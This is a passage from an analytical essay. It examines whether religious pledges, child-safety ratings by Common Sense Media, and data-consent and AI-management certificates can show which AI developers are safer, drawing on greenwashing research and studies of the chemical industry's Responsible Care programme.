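Most of the companies that train the most capable models are missing from the Rome Call's signatories. Fortune (2020) wrote at the launch that Facebook, Google and Amazon were "notably absent" but might sign later. In December 2026, the news list on the RenAIssance Foundation's home page still showed Salesforce as the most recent company to sign. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI appear neither in that list nor among the technology companies that the Academy named as earlier signatories when Salesforce joined.

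The Call doesn't help a customer choose between those five developers, because none of them has signed it. An endorsement can't distinguish safer developers from less safe ones if none of them has it, just as it can't if they all do. The five may have declined to sign, never applied, or never been asked. Without knowing which, it would be a mistake to count the missing signature against Anthropic or xAI.

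### What the Call's authors say it is for

Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar and ethics professor, is the foundation's scientific director. "The Rome Call for AI is not about evaluation or compliance," he says in an article that Cisco published on its news site when it joined. He calls it a voluntary "offer of value" and compares it to Central Park in New York, where the city took land away from developers and made the whole area around it more valuable. He hopes companies will come to see that ethical principles also benefit everybody, until the Call can disappear without anyone noticing.

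Paglia had described a similar aim at the launch. He wanted to start a movement that would draw in public institutions, charities and industries, and to begin developing a common language for AI ethics. These are reasonable aims for a church, but like the case for inviting Olah, they do not depend on the company being safer than its competitors. If the Call makes a careless company slightly less careless, it has done some good, even though the signature would mislead anyone who took it as a sign that the company was already careful.

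The foundation does have entry requirements, and on paper they are fairly demanding. According to its *Join Us* page, the RenAIssance Foundation seeks organisations that have shown "over time, and through concrete actions" that they want to invest in AI ethics, and that have done nothing incompatible with the principles. Those that join must make concrete commitments, promote the Call, recruit other signatories where they can and report on what they have done. If someone enforced these rules, a signature would be some evidence of good conduct, because a company with a bad record would not get in and one that did nothing after signing would have nothing to report.

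Nothing on the same page explains who examines an applicant's record, who reads the reports or how a signatory could lose its place. The foundation's news list includes signings, conferences and partnerships, but no refusals, reviews or removals. The foundation may have turned applicants away privately, as a Vatican office probably would out of tact. But private refusals help the public only if there are enough of them to keep careless companies out, and outsiders can't count them. Under the page's first requirement, signatories should be organisations whose size, credibility and impact could give AI ethics a "decisive acceleration", so the foundation will find it hard to refuse a famous company.

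Paglia said in 2020 that signing has consequences for companies "in terms of costs". By Spence's condition, those costs would make a signature informative if they were higher for careless companies. They would be higher for a careless company that kept its promise, since it would have more to change, but one that didn't keep it only had to travel to Rome to sign. Even the companies that meant to keep the promise may have had little to change. Cisco already had six AI principles of its own, which it describes as largely aligned with the Call's, and its chief executive, Chuck Robbins, said at the signing that the Call matched the company's "core belief". This is equally consistent with Cisco being a careful company and with the principles being so general that nearly every large company has already written something like them.

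### The Faith-AI Covenant

OpenAI and Anthropic both attended the first round table of a newer religious initiative, the Faith-AI Covenant, in New York on 30 April 2026. The Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities, a Geneva-based group that works against extremism and human trafficking, held it in partnership with Joanna Shields, a former Google and Facebook executive and British politician who now runs the technology firm Precognition. The two companies met Sikh, Hindu, Jewish, Baha'i, Buddhist, Muslim and Christian representatives, along with the Center for Humane Technology and other civil-society groups, according to IBTimes UK's *New York Hosts Inaugural Faith-AI Covenant Roundtable*.

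The organisers want to produce what Shields calls a "set of norms or principles" that companies will abide by, though it will have no legal force. Further meetings have followed. At one in Nairobi in October, African religious leaders discussed young people's well-being, radicalisation and the place of African languages in AI systems (Christian Daily International, *African faith leaders discuss AI safety and ethics at Nairobi roundtable*, 2026). The fourth meeting was due in Singapore on 4 December (Al Bayan, *سنغافورة تستضيف غداً الاجتماع الرابع لمبادرة "ميثاق بوصلة الإيمان والذكاء الاصطناعي"*, 2026), and a final summit is planned for Abu Dhabi.

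OpenAI and Anthropic both attended, so attendance can't show which is the safer company. It might still distinguish them from developers that stayed away, but only if those developers had a chance to come, and the organisers expect more companies at later meetings. The New York meeting was held under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. If one company's staff gave thoughtful answers about vulnerable users and the other's did not, the rabbis and bishops in the room could not tell outsiders which company gave which answers.

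Some advocates of AI regulation think the meetings do harm. "At best it's a distraction," said Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the nonprofit Humane Intelligence and was US science envoy for AI under President Biden. At worst, she told the Associated Press in an article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, it draws attention away from "things that really matter". She suspects that Silicon Valley naively hoped to find universal principles of ethics, found none, and is now trying religion to handle the grey areas. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, wants people to ask whether to build AI systems at all. Baker objects that participants in such conversations assume companies will build them and discuss only how to make them turn out well.

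Shields replies that regulation "can't keep up" with the technology, while religious leaders have long experience of looking after people's moral safety and speak for billions of followers. She also thinks direct contact matters because the people building AI understand its power and most of them "want to do it right". Dana Humaid Al Marzouqi, who heads the alliance, adds that AI raises "a profoundly human question, not only a technical one". In *Why faith leaders must be at the table*, an opinion article for a Kenyan newspaper, she points out that young Africans already ask AI questions they once took to parents, pastors and imams.

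Al Marzouqi is surely right that clergy know something about that kind of conversation, and a developer could learn from them how a chatbot should answer a grieving teenager. Chowdhury's worry about distraction is harder to assess, since no one knows what legislators would have done with the attention. But by saying that "most of them" want to do it right, Shields concedes that some AI builders may not. The public would like to know which ones do, and a meeting open to all of them will not reveal it. The planned covenant could do better if the organisers monitored the companies and published what they found. They intend some monitoring but have not yet said who would do it or what would happen to a company that failed.

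### Why unchecked pledges attract free riders

Research on greenwashing helps explain who signs such pledges. In *The Drivers of Greenwashing* (2011), Magali Delmas and Vanessa Burbano sort firms by whether their environmental performance is good or bad and whether they advertise it. Greenwashing firms perform badly and advertise anyway. Delmas and Burbano see lax and uncertain regulation as a central cause, because a firm that faces little punishment for a misleading claim has little reason to avoid one. Pressure from customers, investors and competitors adds to the problem by rewarding such claims.

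A pledge fits this account well because it is a favourable claim about conduct that outsiders can't easily check. A technology company that signs one stands to gain trust. Cisco cites its own survey, in which 60% of consumers said they had already lost trust in organisations because of their use of AI, and IBM's John Kelly said at the launch of the Rome Call that society would trust AI more when people saw it built "on a foundation of ethics". The company may also gain lighter regulation. Fortune noted that critics had accused the Partnership on AI, an ethics body to which Microsoft and IBM belonged, of using its influence to weaken government rules.

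Suppose, using invented numbers, that signing a pledge brings any company goodwill worth 10. A careful company already does what the pledge requires, so it gains 10 by signing. A careless company would have to spend 50 to keep the promise, more than the goodwill is worth, but it can also sign and change nothing. If someone exposes this, the company loses 100.

| Chance of exposure | Careful company signs | Careless company signs and changes nothing | Who signs |
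|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | +10 | 10 − 2 = +8 | Both |
| 10% | +10 | 10 − 10 = 0 | Careful; careless indifferent |
| 20% | +10 | 10 − 20 = −10 | Careful only |

At a 2% chance of exposure, both companies sign, so the signature has a likelihood ratio of 1. The careless company free-rides on goodwill that depends on other signatories behaving well. At 20%, the careless company stays out, and the signature becomes informative even though the pledge's wording is the same. The Rome Call is probably near the top of this table, because its principles are vague enough that a breach would be hard to prove and nobody has the job of looking for one.

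Raising the chance of exposure can also make firms less open, as Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell showed in *Greenwash* (2011). They modelled a firm that chooses which of its known environmental successes and failures to disclose. An activist group may audit the firm and punish it for publishing the good news while hiding the bad. Firms with middling prospects are the most tempted to disclose selectively. The threat of punishment deters some of them, but under certain conditions a firm responds by disclosing less, because it may not know its full record and saying nothing is safer than giving an incomplete account.

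Careful companies could also stay out of a policed pledge. If the auditors in the example wrongly condemned a careful signatory 12% of the time, a careful company would expect to lose 2 by signing, so it would not sign. A sponsor therefore needs checks that are accurate as well as strict, but the risk of error does little to justify having no auditors.

### Responsible Care, a pledge with measured results

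There is no known study of how the Rome Call has affected companies' behaviour, and one would be difficult to design. The chemical industry, however, had a similar pledge for long enough to measure its effects. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and ruined the reputation of chemical companies in general. Canadian producers responded with a programme called Responsible Care, and the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in 1988. Members had to commit to guiding principles and to codes of practice on subjects such as preventing pollution, running plants safely and preparing for emergencies. In the programme's first years, no independent auditor checked whether members complied.

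Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register where US factories must by law report their releases of listed chemicals. Their data covered about 3,600 facilities belonging to some 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's releases with the amount expected for its size and industry, because a large pesticide factory will always release more than a small soap factory, however carefully its managers run it.

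Firms in the Responsible Care programme tended to be dirtier than comparable firms outside it. They did not improve faster after joining, and King and Lenox found evidence that they improved more slowly than non-members, during years when the industry as a whole was getting cleaner. A customer who preferred suppliers with the Responsible Care logo would on average have bought from dirtier firms than one who ignored it.

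The comparison could mislead if members and non-members differed in ways the data did not capture. Perhaps the firms that joined were those that found it hardest to cut pollution, and they would have done even worse without the programme. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to address this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. They used instrumental variables, a statistical method that relies on a factor that affects whether a firm joins but has no other connection with how much its plants pollute. The method uses only the differences in membership that come from that factor. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants of non-members. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equals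 roughly four years of normal progress.

The two studies answer different questions. The 2013 study estimates how joining affected a plant. People judging a logo need to know whether the firms that display it are better than the firms that do not, for whatever reason, and King and Lenox's finding that dirtier firms joined is more direct evidence on that question. A programme that recruited the worst polluters and reformed them a little would have been good for the environment but still a bad guide for customers. Responsible Care seems to have failed both to reduce its members' pollution and to guide customers to cleaner firms.

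The programme did better on accidents. In a companion study, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that it prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69% reduction, which implies a fall from roughly 4.3 to 1.3. That is a large effect for a programme without outside inspectors, and a reason to hesitate before calling unchecked pledges worthless.

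A plausible explanation is that an explosion hurts the company that causes it by killing employees, destroying equipment and attracting press coverage, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. Managers therefore had their own reasons to follow good safety codes once the association supplied them. If this is right, an unchecked pledge by AI developers would work best against failures that immediately embarrass the developer, such as a chatbot insulting customers. It would do less about risks that fall mainly on outsiders or that competitors are also taking. The result also means that the same logo can indicate better conduct in one area and worse conduct in another.

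Studies have found similar results outside the chemical industry. American ski resorts started a voluntary environmental programme in 2000, also without outside inspection or penalties. In *Is Greener Whiter?* (2004), Jorge Rivera and Peter de Leon used grades from environmental groups to compare western resorts that joined with those that did not. Participants tended to have lower grades. Resorts with poor records perhaps had the most to gain from a green label, as adverse selection would predict.

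The chemical association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, eventually stopped relying on members' word and from 2005 required them to have independent auditors certify their management systems. The two pollution studies use data that end in 1996 and 2001, before certification began, so they can't show whether it solved the problem. Certification should at least have made membership harder to fake, since a firm without a management system would have to build one or leave. But the auditors certify that a company has proper procedures for setting goals, assigning responsibility and correcting mistakes, and a company can have all of these while its emissions remain high. Anyone who cares about pollution would still want to look at the register.

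### Where the comparison fails

Unlike the Rome Call, Responsible Care was an industry's own programme. The trade association was funded by its members and lobbied for them, so it would have lost money and influence by expelling a large polluter. The Academy has no such duty to defend technology companies, and a pope who publicly rebuked a signatory would get far more attention than a trade association could. Some executives may also take a promise more seriously if they made it in the Vatican. Religious sponsors have been willing to police companies before. Leon Sullivan, a Baptist minister, attached graded reports to his code for American companies in apartheid South Africa.

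Companies also joined the two pledges differently. American chemical firms had to accept Responsible Care to belong to their trade association, which large firms had many other reasons to join. Some of the dirtier members may have joined mainly for the lobbying. Companies sign the Rome Call individually and get little from it besides a connection to the Church. This could worsen adverse selection, because companies that need moral credit have the most reason to sign, or lessen it, because companies whose executives do not care about ethics may not bother. Five signatures are too few to show which effect is stronger.

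In other respects the chemical programme had the advantage. Engineers who knew what a safe plant looks like wrote detailed codes for it, where the Rome Call has single sentences. Outsiders could also look up a member's toxic releases in a register created by law, which is how researchers discovered that the logo was misleading. The public has no equivalent register of how well AI developers test their models or protect them from theft, so if many careless companies were signing the Rome Call, it might take much longer for anyone to notice.

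The foundation could reduce that difficulty without hiring engineers. Its signatories have already agreed to report what they do, so it could publish their reports side by side and leave a blank for each company that did not send one. Readers would still have only the companies' own accounts, but they could see which signatories had nothing specific to report.

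## Common Sense Media, a rater that works with OpenAI

Common Sense Media, an American children's charity, does the checking that the Rome Call lacks. Parents have used its age ratings of films and television for two decades, and since 2023 it has also graded AI products on their risk to young people, often unfavorably. The charity also lobbies for laws on children's technology, has campaigned alongside OpenAI, and takes money from Anthropic and from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that holds a large stake in OpenAI. It graded OpenAI's products throughout these dealings, so outsiders can check the grades for signs that the relationship influenced them.

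### How the charity tests AI products

Since May 2026, the charity's Youth AI Safety Institute has run the testing. The institute's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* describes the procedure. Staff first ask the company for information, and proceed even if it doesn't answer. Where they can, they open accounts registered to children or teenagers, with the product's protections for minors switched on. They then talk to the product while posing as curious, vulnerable or provocative teenagers. They often repeat a prompt because a chatbot's answers may vary.

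The institute grades each product on eight principles, such as keeping children safe and using data responsibly. It pays special attention to "Red Line" harms, which include helping a child to commit suicide, reinforcing delusions and facilitating sexual exploitation. It currently expects a product to recognise at least 95% of clear disclosures of a crisis. The grade for each harm depends on how serious it would be and how likely it is. The institute distinguishes five levels of each, and the table gives the grades at the two ends of its likelihood scale:

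| Seriousness of the harm | Grade if the harm is unlikely | Grade if the harm is expected |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minimal | Low |
| Limited | Minimal | Moderate |
| Considerable | Low | High |
| Significant | Moderate | Unacceptable |
| Severe | High | Unacceptable |

A severe harm counts as unacceptable at every level of likelihood above the lowest.

A severe harm that happens often enough determines the overall grade, however well the product does elsewhere. The institute says its researchers use judgement rather than applying the table mechanically.

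The researchers also consider how many children a product reaches. That makes sense for a legislator who wants to know where most of the harm is, but it complicates comparisons between companies, because two chatbots with identical safeguards could get different grades if one has more young users. American children mention ChatGPT far more often than any other chatbot, while relatively few teenagers report using Claude.

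### The grades and the dealings with OpenAI

In August 2024, the charity Common Sense Media rated Claude minimal risk, its best grade, and Gemini low risk, its second best, according to its *New Analysis of Generative AI Chatbots Shows Signs of Improvement and Risks* (2024). It rated Perplexity, an AI search engine, high risk. Axios' *Chatbots pose unique risks to teens* (2024) reports that the charity praised Anthropic for being clear about Claude's principles and limitations, even though Claude was not designed for people under 18.

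The grades became much harsher in 2025. In October, Common Sense Media (2025) raised ChatGPT's risk rating from moderate to high and rated Sora, OpenAI's video generator, an unacceptable risk. ChatGPT could by then alert parents when a child wrote about suicide, but in the charity's tests the alerts often arrived more than 24 hours later. Common Sense Media's *Youth AI Safety Institute* lists two versions of Gemini for young users as high risk and Meta AI as an unacceptable risk. In November, working with a Stanford laboratory, Common Sense Media (2025) judged ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI unsafe for teenagers who want mental-health support.

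The table sets the main overall grades beside the charity's dealings with OpenAI. The dates for 2026 come from the Youth AI Safety Institute.

| Date | Grades | Dealings with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | | Partnership on guidelines and teaching materials |
| August 2024 | Claude minimal, Gemini low, Perplexity high | |
| Before autumn 2025 | ChatGPT moderate, Meta AI unacceptable | |
| Autumn 2025 | Gemini high, ChatGPT high, Sora unacceptable | OpenAI's lobbyists oppose the charity's bill, and the governor vetoes it |
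| December 2025 | | OpenAI files a rival ballot measure |
| January 2026 | Grok unacceptable | The two ballot measures merge |
| March 2026 | Claude moderate | |
| May 2026 | | The OpenAI Foundation helps fund the new institute |
| July 2026 | Google Search's AI features unacceptable | |
| October 2026 | ChatGPT for Teens unacceptable | |

ChatGPT's rating has fallen from moderate to unacceptable, even though OpenAI works with the charity. This is evidence against the simplest kind of capture, in which a company works with its rater and gets better grades in return.

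But competitors' grades fell as well. Claude went from minimal to moderate and Gemini from low to high, so all three chatbots have dropped two places on the five-point scale. The charity changed its tests over these years, and the companies changed their products, so nobody can tell from the grades alone whether any chatbot became more dangerous. The comparison suggests that the charity neither spared its partner nor singled it out. ChatGPT's grade of October 2026 removed a difference that could have looked like favoritism in late 2025, when ChatGPT had lost one place and Gemini two.

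### The October 2026 test of ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. It is a set of protections and features that ChatGPT turns on for accounts known or suspected to belong to people aged 13 to 17. The Youth AI Safety Institute had already run its full set of tests on ChatGPT in July and early August, so it repeated the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts after the launch. It tried more than 4,000 prompts across both rounds, according to its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*.

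Some protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual role-play. But after the launch, ChatGPT failed to refer teenagers to crisis support in more than one in four of the cases where testers thought it should have. It fell below the 95% threshold on three of the five Red Line harms. Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, but no parent received an alert. Test accounts registered to adults never switched to the teenage version, even after testers told ChatGPT they were 13. The institute asked OpenAI to stop marketing the product and to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it was safe.

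OpenAI disputed much of this, according to *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026). It said that linking a parent's account to a teenager's can take several hours and that the institute did much of its alert testing before the link was complete. The institute did receive alerts on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, and concluded that the alerts depend on an account's history. OpenAI's explanation also fits, because accounts that old would have finished linking. The institute could find out which explanation is right by linking an account, waiting a few days and then making a single explicit disclosure.

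OpenAI's answer on crisis referrals is weaker. It said its own larger-scale data showed ChatGPT giving hotline details to more users under 18. That could be true even if ChatGPT still missed a quarter of the cases that needed a referral, and outsiders can't examine the data. OpenAI also said it deliberately waits for several signals before judging a user's age, which may take up to two weeks, and provides some extra protection in the meantime. More testing won't resolve the part of this disagreement that is about how cautious a company should be.

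### How two rival ballot measures became one

In their first partnership, in January 2024, the charity and OpenAI agreed to write guidelines and educational materials on AI for families and teachers, according to Kelly's *Common Sense Media to Collaborate with OpenAI on AI Guidelines and Education*. They also planned to use the charity's ratings to select "family-friendly" GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT.

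By 2025 Common Sense Media and OpenAI were on opposite sides of AB 1064, a California bill to protect children from chatbots. The charity co-sponsored the bill, and lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology companies worked against it, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October. The charity then proposed taking the issue to voters through a ballot measure.

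OpenAI responded in December with its own measure, which largely repeated a law that Newsom had just signed. That law requires providers of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users with suicidal thoughts and to remind people every three hours that they are talking to AI. According to CalMatters, both measures provided that the one with more "yes" votes would win. A mild measure with a large advertising budget could therefore have defeated the charity's stricter one, and critics accused OpenAI of trying to do this.

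On 9 January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media announced a joint measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) called it the strongest measure of its kind in the United States. It would require companies to estimate users' ages, give parents controls and alerts, and stop their chatbots from simulating romantic relationships with children. Independent auditors would report child-safety risks to the state's attorney general. This went well beyond OpenAI's own proposal.

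In the joint measure, the charity also gave up a ban on smartphones in schools and a ban on minors using chatbots capable of erotic conversation. Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* reports that the measure also dropped the private right of action, which would have let individuals sue companies that broke the new rules. The attorney general would enforce the rules instead. OpenAI had little at stake in school phone bans, but families were already suing it over suicides, so a new ground for lawsuits could have been expensive.

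Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, spoke openly to KQED about what the company gained from working with Common Sense Media. He said the charity has credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents, and that building trust matters for "the societal license to be able to operate". Less than three months earlier, the charity had told parents that ChatGPT was a high risk to their children.

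The charity joined forces with OpenAI, which had filed a competing measure and could have paid for a long campaign. It did not compare AI developers and choose the most careful one, so the joint announcement was not a sign that OpenAI was the safer company. A developer that had quietly accepted the charity's original proposal would have had no rival measure to merge, and might never have appeared beside Steyer, the charity's founder. This kind of selection could easily give the endorsement a likelihood ratio below 1.

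### The coalition that OpenAI paid for

The planned campaign for the joint measure never took place. The measure went on hold after meetings in February, according to Wikipedia's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*, and attention moved to the state legislature. In March, the privacy group EPIC (2026) and other organisations urged OpenAI to withdraw the measure, arguing that it defined children's protections too narrowly and limited families' ability to sue. A critic quoted by LAist pointed out that legislators would need a two-thirds majority to change the measure once voters had approved it, which would make it hard to respond to new dangers.

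Common Sense Media's *Statement on New Legislation in California to Protect Kids from Unsafe AI* (2026) backed a new bill from three legislators on 26 March. In August, OpenAI (2026) asked Newsom to sign SB 1119, a children's chatbot bill by the same three legislators.

Meanwhile, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition had been asking child-safety organisations for support. OpenAI had pledged $10 million to the effort and, as of April 2026, was its only funder. Three of OpenAI's lawyers had formed the committee the day before the merger was announced, according to Mysterium VPN's blog, which summarises a San Francisco Standard investigation. Emails sent in February described the initiative as "sponsored by Common Sense".

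Futurism's *Open Secrets* relates that several organisers told the Standard they had no idea OpenAI had founded, funded and directed the coalition. At least two groups withdrew, and one organiser described "a very grimy feeling". Josh Golin, who runs the children's group Fairplay, learned of OpenAI's role beforehand and declined to join. Some of the public may have been misled too, since an NBC station in the San Francisco area presented OpenAI as "joining forces" with the coalition, according to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence*.

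The groups that signed without knowing who was behind the coalition had endorsed some child safety proposals without judging OpenAI, so their names were not evidence about the company. The withdrawals show that at least some would have refused if they had known. The emails show how a company can use a respected charity's name to obtain endorsements from others. Anyone who counted each group on the coalition's list as a separate endorsement would have counted the charity's reputation several times. The emails do not prove that Common Sense Media helped to conceal anything, and its own press release in January had named OpenAI in the headline.

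### Who pays for the institute

The Youth AI Safety Institute opened on 5 May 2026 with a budget of $20 million a year. The institute's *We're crash-testing AI* lists Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest as its industry funders. The other funders include the Walton Family Foundation, the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, the Bezos Family Foundation and several wealthy investors. The list does not include how much each funder gave.

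The institute says it alone decides its standards, tests and results. Companies see the findings before publication and can point out factual errors, but they can't edit or block a report. Each assessment discloses that makers of tested products help pay for the work. The advisers include former US surgeon general Vivek Murthy and a former head of AI at Apple.

In *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute*, Hendrix (2026) asked Bruce Reed, the charity's head of AI, about the conflict of interest. Reed replied that the charity had spent 20 years earning its independence and that companies "yelled at" it all the time about their ratings. He added that the institute would leave advocacy to the rest of the charity. This separates the testers from the people who negotiate with companies over laws, though both work for the same organisation.

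These protections are useful, but most of them apply after someone has decided to fund the institute. Its published rules don't commit OpenAI's foundation or Anthropic to keep paying after a bad grade. A rater that already had several years of funding, or had no single large funder, would have less to fear from giving one. Because the amounts are secret, parents can't tell how close the institute is to that position.

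### Four routes of capture

A rater can be captured through money, access, shared projects or fear of losing influence. This can happen without a bribe or even a conscious decision to be lenient.

A rater that hopes for another grant may soften its judgement of the funder. The October grade is good evidence that this had not happened with OpenAI, whose foundation was helping to fund the institute when the institute's staff told parents to keep their children off ChatGPT. The risk is still worth taking seriously, because an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how much it can matter who pays the inspector.

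Anthropic's case is less clear because it is a funder with a comparatively good grade. Common Sense Media (2026) moved Claude to moderate risk in March, less than six weeks before the institute opened. Its testers praised Claude's firm and consistent response to crises within a single conversation. They also found that when Claude refused to give detailed information about harmful substances to someone who had disclosed suicidal thoughts, that person could immediately get it by opening a new chat. The charity called such failures "real and reproducible, not edge cases".

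A reader could reasonably ask why this earned only a moderate grade, since the institute's present table gives a severe harm at least a high-risk grade even if it is unlikely. The charity may have thought these failures less serious than that, or considered that Claude has few young users and doesn't allow users under 18. Both would be legitimate reasons. The charity had also given Claude the best possible grade in 2024, well before the institute existed, and the new grade was two places worse. All this makes it unlikely that the grade was a favour to a future funder, but the institute could help explain it by publishing the severity and likelihood it assigned to each failure.

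Common Sense Media mostly doesn't depend on companies for access, because it tests products that anyone can use. OpenAI could not have stopped the October assessment by refusing to cooperate. But the institute sees only how a product behaves, so it could not check OpenAI's data on hotline referrals, for instance, or find out why the parental alerts had failed. Reed says that the charity deals "directly with the top people at these companies". It could lose those conversations if it angered them, but the testers could still do their work.

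Shared projects give a rater a stake in its partner's reputation, because if a charity tells voters that a company is serious about protecting children, a damning test soon afterwards will embarrass them both. The high-risk grade of October 2025 was a weak test of whether that stake affects ratings, because the charity and OpenAI were fighting over AB 1064 at the time. The grade of October 2026 was a stronger test, since it came after nine months in which the two had publicly supported the same measure. Tom Siegel, who leads the institute, said that the launch of ChatGPT for Teens looked like a marketing announcement without the engineering to support it. By then, though, the ballot measure was no longer an active campaign that a bad grade could damage.

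A group that campaigns for new laws may also go easy on a powerful company to keep a say in how the rules are written. This source of bias is the hardest to rule out here. The charity dropped the right to sue, which mattered to OpenAI, and then called the resulting measure the strongest in the country. According to LAist, critics complained that it had negotiated only with OpenAI and left out allied advocates.

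Ordinary bargaining explains the same facts. California's ride-hailing and delivery companies spent $200 million in 2020 to pass a ballot measure that suited them, and a charity facing a similar opponent might sensibly settle for most of what it wanted. Steyer told KQED he was interested in any strategy that would turn child-safety rules into law. His support for the legislators' bill in March also suggests the charity had not tied itself to OpenAI's version.

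The grades are therefore much stronger evidence than the merger about whether the rater is independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an independent rater with the October evidence would call ChatGPT for Teens unacceptable 80% of the time, and a captured one 20% of the time. The grade then has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of independence. If an independent charity would have accepted the January compromise 60% of the time and a captured one 90% of the time, the merger has a ratio of only 1.5 in favour of capture. Together they still favour independence by about 2.7 to 1. This conclusion applies best to the testers, because a charity could grade products honestly while its negotiators asked for less than they might have won.

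Influence over the choice of topics would be even harder to see. The institute spends much of its effort on matters such as parental alerts and crisis referrals, which companies can improve without giving up young customers. Funders might prefer that work to research on whether children should have chatbots at all, but so might worried parents whose children already use them. The charity has not avoided OpenAI. It assessed ChatGPT for Teens within two months of the launch and recommended that teenagers stop using it. It has also tested all the other best-known American chatbots.

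### What the grades leave out

The institute judges present risks to children and says it leaves aside "potential future harms or risks". Reed told Hendrix that about a dozen national institutes already study dangers to national security and human survival, but none concentrates on immediate harms to children. That gap is a good reason for the institute to exist, but its focus on present harms means its grades can't rank developers on how well they prevent a catastrophe.

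The charity's treatment of Anthropic shows how wide this gap is. In early 2026 Anthropic withdrew a promise not to train models above a certain level of capability unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. In its March assessment, the charity called this the loss of the company's flagship safety commitment. It also said it based its grade mainly on what products do, and it still rated Claude low risk for transparency and accountability. That is defensible advice for a parent who wants to know how Claude will talk to a 15-year-old. Someone comparing how developers limit dangerous capabilities would probably give the withdrawn promise far more weight.

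The same caution applies to OpenAI's bad grade, which covers how a chatbot treats teenagers, not how the company guards against catastrophe. The two kinds of safety share some causes, such as whether managers delay a launch when a test goes badly. If Siegel is right that OpenAI advertised protections before they worked, its other safety announcements deserve a little more scepticism.

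## Fairly Trained and ISO/IEC 42001, two certificates for AI developers

Common Sense Media grades companies without being asked, but a company that wants a certificate has to apply, pay a fee and meet criteria set in advance. Two of the certificates that AI companies can hold today are nearly useless for ranking the leading developers by safety, because none of those developers appears to hold one and most hold the other. The first is from Fairly Trained, a nonprofit that checks whether companies had consent to use their training data. The second is ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how a company manages the risks of AI.

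### Consent for training data

Generative AI models learn from huge collections of text, music and pictures, much of it copyrighted. Many developers argue that they don't need permission because American law allows some "fair use" of copyrighted work. Fairly Trained started in January 2024 to certify companies that do get permission. It won't certify any model that relies on fair use or a similar exception. Its founder recalls in Scientific American's *This Computer Scientist Seeks a Future Where AI Development Values Copyright* that people kept asking which companies trained on licensed work, and that a certificate seemed the quickest way to show them.

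Fairly Trained's *Licensed Model Certification* requires that everything a model learned from be owned by the developer, covered by a contract to train on it, in the public domain, or available under a suitable open licence. The same rule applies to any outside model the developer builds on and any model that generated its synthetic data. The developer must also check that its suppliers hold the rights they sell, and keep records of the data used in each training run.

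The applicant fills in a short online form and then sends a written submission, which the nonprofit reviews, sometimes asking for more information. The review costs $150 to $500, depending on the company's revenue, and the certificate costs $500 to $6,000 a year. Fairly Trained re-evaluates each certificate annually. The published procedure doesn't require anyone to inspect the data, so a company could lie. But the lie would be in writing, and copyright owners regularly sue AI companies over training data. In such a case, a court could order the company to hand over its records.

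The Fairly Trained certificate's design is promising under Spence's condition. Almost any company can easily afford the fee, but a developer that copied its data without permission would have to buy licences and train a new model, while one that already had licences would only need to describe them. The certificate is therefore much less attractive to developers that lack permission than the TRUSTe privacy seal was to untrustworthy websites. It probably distinguishes clearly between companies that obtained consent for their training data and those that didn't.

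Fairly Trained counts a licence from a record label or a stock-image library as consent, even if the musician or photographer never heard about it. In NISO's *AAP Announces Support for AI-Certification Nonprofit* (2024), Fairly Trained acknowledges that creators disagree about whether companies should need each creator's permission.

Most of the certified companies are small and work with sound. An early list from Fairly Trained had 13 entries, including a maker of soundscapes for sleep, a tool that changes people's voices in real time, and Frostbite Orckings, a virtual heavy metal band. KL3M was the first large language model to qualify, according to Fairly Trained's *Announcing our newly certified models (including LLM & speech) and new supporters*. Two music companies, Jen and Kits AI, later had individual models certified. Fairly Trained's *Updating our individual model certification*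 explains that one product may combine several models trained on different data, so these companies must tell users which parts the certificate doesn't cover.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are not on the list. They would find it very hard to qualify in 2026, because their main models were trained on large amounts of unlicensed web text. The certificate therefore can't help anyone choose between them. It could still be weak evidence of a smaller company's good character, because that company paid for data that its competitors took for free. However, a company that sells to record labels or cautious businesses also has a commercial reason to avoid copyright lawsuits.

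A reader may infer from this certificate that the company satisfied Fairly Trained about its rights to the certified model's training data. The certificate doesn't establish that every creator agreed to the use of their work, or that the company tests, secures and releases its models carefully.

### How an ISO/IEC 42001 audit works

ISO/IEC 42001 is much closer to the subject of safety. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published it in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, objectives and processes an organisation uses to run its AI work. Private certification bodies do the audits, not ISO, according to a 2026 overview by CEPA, a think tank. Accreditation bodies oversee the certifiers, and since 2025 there has also been a standard for the certifiers themselves (ISO, 2025).

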